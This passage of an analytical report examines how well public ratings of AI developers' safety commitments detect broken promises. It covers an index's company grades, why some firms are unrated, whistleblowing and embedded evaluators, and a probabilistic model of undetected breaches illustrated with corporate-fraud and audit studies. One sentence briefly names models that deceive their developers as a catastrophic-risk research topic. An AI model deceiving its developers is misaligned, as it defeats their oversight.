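| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
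| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while its table gives a C. The C fits the other grades better, because the institute seems to round down. For example, it did not round Anthropic's 2.66 up to the 2.7 needed for a B-.

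Z.ai scored higher than Mistral mainly because of its C- for current harms, an area that includes public safety benchmarks. Z.ai also got a D- for safety frameworks, although it hasn't published one, partly because reviewers credited its dedicated safety team. The institute says the four companies without frameworks got some credit for signing relevant safety commitments. A company can therefore raise its grade slightly by signing a commitment it has not kept, though Mistral still got an F.

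The index is mostly about safety practices. Only one indicator directly concerns the Seoul commitments, and four more grade the quality of the frameworks. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume their official statements are true. It also keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

### Why the index includes Mistral but not Microsoft

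The institute mainly selects companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones. For this edition, it used the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It also includes at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia.

Mistral is the only European company in the index, so the regional rule is enough to explain its selection. The rule gives no reason to add Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, MiniMax or 01.AI, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek already represent Asia. Nor does it give a reason to add Cohere, which is Canadian, because the US companies already represent North America.

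Any of these companies could still have qualified on capability. DeepSeek had no top-ten model on the selection date either, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. That exception helps only companies already in the index.

The rule works worst for Microsoft and Amazon. In a ranking of models, the OpenAI models in Microsoft's products count for OpenAI, and the Anthropic models on Amazon's cloud count for Anthropic. Microsoft launched its own MAI-Thinking-1 in June, after the selection date, and Amazon's own Nova Premier had trailed its rivals on most general tests. Microsoft and Amazon control many businesses' access to leading models, but the institute doesn't grade how they make decisions about that access.

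The next edition may differ because Amazon has since announced Ergo, Microsoft has released stronger models of its own, and the institute plans to cover more companies and regions.

### AI Lab Watch, the Seoul tracker and SaferAI

Stein-Perlman (2024) launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024 and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unfunded and "just me". In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) rated seven companies. Of the eleven less-watched companies, it included only Microsoft, which scored 3%, compared with 27% for Anthropic.

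About three quarters of Microsoft's score came from its safety research. Microsoft got 1% for risk assessment, the category with the most weight, and nothing for preventing misuse or preparing for extreme security threats. These results don't contradict its much higher score on its White House promises, because Stein-Perlman looks for work on catastrophic risks, such as models that deceive their developers. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. That information predates Microsoft's 2026 framework and the tests of its MAI models.

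The Midas Project assessed all of the first 16 Seoul signatories, including nine of the eleven less-watched companies. Ten of the 16, including Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six organizations got an F. The F grades probably went to IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, the six of the 16 that METR still listed without a proper framework in December 2025.

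Even a small organization can check every signatory on a list, as the Midas Project did with its tracker. Most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. But the tracker's grades date from the days after the deadline, and the organization has since focused much of its effort on OpenAI. Two of the four initiatives on its home page concern only that company.

SaferAI grades only published frameworks, so Cohere got the lowest score for a narrow framework while Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute got no score. A company that mainly wants to avoid a bad grade would do better to publish nothing. The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by giving low grades to companies without a framework, but only those it has selected for its index.

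### Whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits

All these ratings rely heavily on what companies publish, so they are unlikely to reveal a promise a company broke in private. Insiders, reporters and courts are more likely to reveal one, but they too have focused on the leading developers.

Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details or published related procedures. A policy doesn't guarantee that staff feel free to speak, and the institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But employees at Z.ai, where the institute found no clear channel for reporting concerns, have less guidance than those at companies with published policies. G42 has an anonymous hotline for its staff.

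Journalists and watchdogs can build on earlier work when they investigate a leading company. In 2025 two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled existing documents and insider accounts into *The OpenAI Files*, which Fortune (2025) described as a lengthy report on OpenAI's leadership and its commitment to safety. Anyone compiling a comparable report on 01.AI would first have to find insiders willing to talk.

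Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents and put executives under oath, as Elon Musk's case did with OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they connect to chatbots. But a lawsuit usually needs a plaintiff who knows they were harmed and which product was responsible. This is harder to establish for Cohere, whose customers build its models into their own software, or for the Technology Innovation Institute, whose Falcon models anyone can download and run.

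The most specific allegation against any of the less-watched companies concerns Microsoft's test in India, and it became public through a former OpenAI employee. If Microsoft had skipped a review of a model it had built alone, OpenAI's staff would probably never have known.

### Evaluators with inside access

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much more access to their work. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to employees' and compared them to examiners who work inside banks, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

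OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators in this position might notice a test that never reached a model card, or a release that went ahead without a required review. The examples of outside testing at the less-watched companies are narrower. METR reviewed some of Amazon's tests of Nova Premier, outside red-teamers tested Mistral's Large 4, and Microsoft has testing agreements with the US and British governments. Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but not whether the company follows its own release rules. The annual audits G42 has promised would check that more directly.

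Inside access doesn't make evaluators fully independent. Before the autumn agreements, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were concerned that Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid outside testers. OpenAI had also told the institute that outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model.

### Should raters concentrate on the strongest models?

The main argument for focusing on the leading developers is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the strongest models. A rater who finds poor safety practices at Anthropic or OpenAI can warn people before other developers build models with the same abilities. Stein-Perlman is mainly worried that future powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he has good reason to watch the companies most likely to build it.

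Workload is another reason for leaving companies out. The institute already researches 37 indicators for each of nine companies, or 333 combinations, and adding the nine less-watched companies it leaves out would double that number. SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks required 780 judgements.

There may also be little to grade. On risk assessment, the institute found that companies below the top five offered "little to no substance to assess". This is partly a result of weak scrutiny. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that public ratings may encourage companies to improve, especially when a good reputation helps them recruit staff or deal with regulators. A company that nobody rates has less of this incentive.

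Repeated ratings also make it easier to see when a company weakens its policy. In July 2026, Naver published a new framework that left out its earlier checks for loss of control. The institute published an index the same month, but it did not cover Naver.

The evidence that ratings improve behavior is mixed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index after publishing a more detailed framework, though it may have published it to comply with new laws. The top four companies have all weakened their promises to pause, even though they are rated more often than almost any other company. Those retreats at least drew attention, as in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), whereas Mistral had no published framework to weaken.

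Model rankings are also an incomplete guide to danger, because they can miss a small model built for hacking and don't show whether a developer has released the weights.

Raters could reserve their detailed reviews for the leading developers and do a short yearly check of every signatory. They would record whether the company has a framework, what it has changed, and whether it has published dangerous-capability results for its latest flagship. This would take far less work than scoring 37 indicators, and it would have caught Naver's change.

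### Searching in English

A wider check would have to cover documents in several languages. A rater who read only the English version of Naver's 2024 framework, for example, could criticize the company for a line about biochemical weapons that is probably a mistranslation.

The Future of Life Institute has made some effort to address this problem for Chinese companies. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and one of the seven reviewers works in Beijing. It has less reason to do the same for South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, because it grades no companies from either.

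Searching only in English can miss a company's safety policies, which makes it look worse, or complaints in the local press, which makes it look better. Complaints can also be overlooked for reasons other than language. Early complaints about Bing in India were posted on Microsoft's own public forum but drew little attention for months.

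## What the absence of reported breaches can show

Apart from the missing frameworks, the public record contains few specific allegations that any of the eleven less-watched companies broke a safety promise. A company with such a record may have kept its promises, promised too little to break, or broken a promise without anyone noticing. Any of these would explain the lack of reports, but one would expect to find different evidence alongside each.

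| Explanation | What the public record should contain | What someone with inside access should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company complied | Test results and approvals dated before each release | Internal records that match the public ones |
| The promises were too weak or narrow to break | Text with no threshold, deadline or definition to check | Perhaps careless conduct, but nothing that contradicts the text |
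| Breaches went unseen | Checkable promises, with little evidence of whether the company kept them | Failures from months or years earlier |

Inside access is the best way to tell the explanations apart, but it is rare and often comes late. For example, a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval took about a year and a half to become public.

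The absence of reported breaches can have different explanations for different promises by the same company. Amazon named its tests of Nova Premier on release day, as one would expect if it had complied. But its threshold for automated AI research was too high for the model to cross. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Amazon has kept its promise to review its framework every year.

### The chance that nobody notices

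Suppose a company has committed *b* breaches, and each independently has a probability *d* of becoming public. Each breach stays hidden with probability 1 − *d*, so the chance that all of them stay hidden is (1 − *d*)^*b*.

For a closely watched company, *d* might be 0.5. The chance that three breaches all stay hidden is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For a company that few people watch, *d* might be 0.05, and the chance is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

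The absence of reported breaches is good evidence of compliance for closely watched companies but almost no evidence for little-watched ones. In a hypothetical group of 200 closely watched companies, 100 have committed no breaches and 100 have committed three each. About 12 or 13 of the offenders escape notice, so roughly 112 companies have clean public records, and 100 of those records (89%) are accurate. Among 200 little-watched companies with the same split, about 86 offenders escape notice, so only 100 of about 186 clean records (54%) are accurate.

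These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *d* for AI safety promises, and a real company might have committed one breach or ten. The value of *d* also depends on the promise. Anyone can see that a model card is missing, but perhaps only a few employees know that a team skipped an internal review.

Still, the formula shows how much scrutiny matters. At *d* = 0.05, a company would have to commit about 41 breaches for silence to be as unlikely as it is after three at *d* = 0.5.

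### When one leak reveals everything

The calculation fails if breaches tend to come to light together. Suppose one employee knows about all three and will either reveal them all or say nothing. The chance that no breach is reported is then 1 − *d*, however many breaches there were.

| | Closely watched, *d* = 0.5 | Little watched, *d* = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three breaches all stay hidden, if detections are independent | 12.5% | 86% |
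| Probability of no breaches, given silence | 89% | 54% |
| Three breaches all stay hidden, if one leak reveals them all | 50% | 95% |
| Probability of no breaches, given silence | 67% | 51% |

Even a closely watched company's clean record is much weaker evidence if a single cause could hide all of its breaches. This is a realistic worry, because a non-disparagement agreement or the lack of a whistleblowing channel could do that.

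One detection can also lead to others, because a first scandal may attract reporters and lawyers who then find more breaches. The formula still holds, since this doesn't change the chance that nobody finds the first breach, but it makes counts of reported breaches misleading. If one company has ten reported breaches and another has none, the first company may have had one discovery that led to the other nine.

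### Promises that nobody can break

The formula is no use when a company has promised nothing that anyone could check, because *b* must then be zero and no breach will be reported whatever the company does. Cohere's framework, for example, sets no threshold for biological weapons, so no result on a biology test could put Cohere in breach of it. The absence of such a breach is therefore no evidence of how safe Cohere's models are.

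SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. It concluded that this vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

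A law that enforces a vague framework has the same problem. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Some breaches might go unnoticed even inside the company. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% for involving internal auditors. If nobody at a company has the job of checking whether it keeps its promises, its executives could sincerely deny a breach that had taken place.

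A missing framework differs from an absence of reported breaches because it can be observed directly. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, so anyone can check whether a company has done so, and *d* is close to 1. The records of Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI therefore each contain an observed shortfall.

### What researchers found when they checked

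Corporate climate targets are a close parallel to the AI promises because companies set them voluntarily and usually face no penalty for missing them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used a database of companies' own climate disclosures to follow up 1,041 firms whose emissions-cutting targets expired in 2020. It found that 633 had met their targets, 88 had failed, and 320 had stopped mentioning the target without disclosing the outcome.

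The media covered only three of the 88 failures, or 3.4%, and in each case the firm had already admitted the failure in its own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no case of journalists uncovering a missed target independently, though the information was in a database. The 3.4% is close to the 5% in the example above, and it shows that even a failure on record can escape public attention. It isn't a full estimate of *d*, since the press is only one way for a failure to become known.

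The abandoned targets are more worrying. Some firms had replaced them with more ambitious ones. But where an abandoned target covered a firm's total emissions, the researchers could often work out the result, and 63% of these firms would have missed it. Only 12% of the firms that disclosed an outcome had failed, so someone who looked only at those firms would have been far too optimistic.

Outside auditors don't necessarily solve the problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories.

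About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers then sent independent engineers to a sample of factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the factories were within the legal limit for fine particles, an air pollutant. The engineers found that 41% were.

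The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where they faced checks, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't say which mattered most.

AI developers also usually choose their own outside evaluators and sometimes pay them. This is a reason to give less weight to a favorable outside review if the company chose the reviewer and nobody repeated any of the tests. It doesn't mean that these evaluators falsify results. The Gujarat audits also differed in that the law required them and all sides in the industry already considered the reports unreliable.

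### An estimate of the detection probability

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated *d* for corporate fraud in the United States. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed following the Enron scandal of 2001, its former clients faced new auditors and suspicious journalists and investors. The researchers compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before the collapse and came to light in the two years after it.

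They reasoned that if both groups had been equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct among Andersen's former clients, then *d* is the rate of discovery at ordinary companies divided by the rate at the former clients. For example, if misconduct was discovered at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former clients, *d* would be one third.

Their best estimate of *d* is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The true value is probably lower, because the extra scrutiny is unlikely to have exposed everything. The assumption that the two groups were equally dishonest is reasonable, since Andersen's clients had looked no worse on several measures before the collapse. If *d* is 0.33, three independent breaches would all stay hidden 30% of the time, and an absence of reported breaches would raise a 50% probability of compliance to 77%.

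For securities fraud, the estimated detection rate was 0.47 at large companies and 0.29 at smaller ones. Dyck and colleagues think this is because lawyers have less reason to sue companies that can't pay much. For two other kinds of misconduct, the rate was no lower at small companies. Detection therefore depends on whether anyone has a reason to look. Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung are large companies with many investors watching their accounts, but those investors have little reason to check whether a safety test took place before a release.

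At most of the less-watched companies, the chance that a hidden breach of an AI safety commitment is detected is probably below one third. Investors who lose money to fraud can sue to recover it, but nobody loses money directly when a developer skips a safety review and the model turns out to be harmless.

### The objection that companies are guilty until inspected

A company could fairly object that it can't control how many people investigate it. If its clean record counts for less than that of a closely watched company, it seems to be penalized for other people's lack of interest.

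But low scrutiny only weakens the evidence that a company complied, without adding evidence of a breach. In the example, the absence of reports raised the probability that the little-watched company complied from 50% to 54%. If nobody had been watching, the probability would have stayed at 50%, and it can never fall because reports are absent. Someone who started out 90% confident that the company complied would end up 91% confident.

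The objection would be justified against anyone who treated missing evidence as proof of a broken promise. Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence as zero, which is a suitable way to measure disclosure but can't establish a breach. They acknowledge that a company may have good reasons not to publish, such as keeping its security measures secret or protecting information it shares with governments.

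A company's own silence can count against it, however. Suppose 60% of companies that ran a promised test would publish the result, but only 20% of those that skipped it would publish anything that looked like one. Among 100 companies of each kind, 40 that ran the test and 80 that skipped it would publish nothing, so a company that published nothing would have only a one-in-three chance of having run the test. The abandoned climate targets fit this pattern. The inference is stronger when an honest company could easily have published. A missing table of benchmark scores is therefore stronger evidence than missing details about how a company guards its model weights.

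The evidence is mixed on whether companies behave worse when nobody is watching. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution once audits became more reliable, and Jiang and colleagues found that firms with more media coverage of their emissions met their targets more often. But *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents when the US chemical industry's voluntary safety program began to require outside certification in 2005. The data covered 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010.

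If scrutiny improves conduct, a little-watched company should be more likely to breach its commitments than a closely watched one. But that is a claim about how companies behave in general, and it needs evidence other than the lack of reports about Naver or G42.
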